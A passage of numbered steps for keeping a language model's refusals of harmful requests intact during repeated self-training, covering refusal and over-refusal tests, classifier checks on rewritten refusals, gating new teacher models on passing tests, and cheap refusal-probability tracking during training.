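2. Run the usual tests of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes without any cue or instruction that the teacher saw, and count the refusals lost since the aligned model.
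3. Run a classifier on all rewritten refusals and read a sample by hand. Count how many remain on each topic, and restore originals where topics have thinned out. Use a different classifier for the final safety test.
4. Let a new model write data or act as teacher only after it passes the safety and over-refusal tests. If it fails, go back to the last version that passed.
5. During training, track the probability that the model starts with a refusal on a few dozen harmful requests that aren't in the buffer. Watch for unusually long responses too. Both checks are cheap enough to run every few dozen updates.
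6. Every few rounds, train a comparison model from the aligned model, using the original buffer and all the task data so far. If it is clearly safer at the same task performance, continue from that model.
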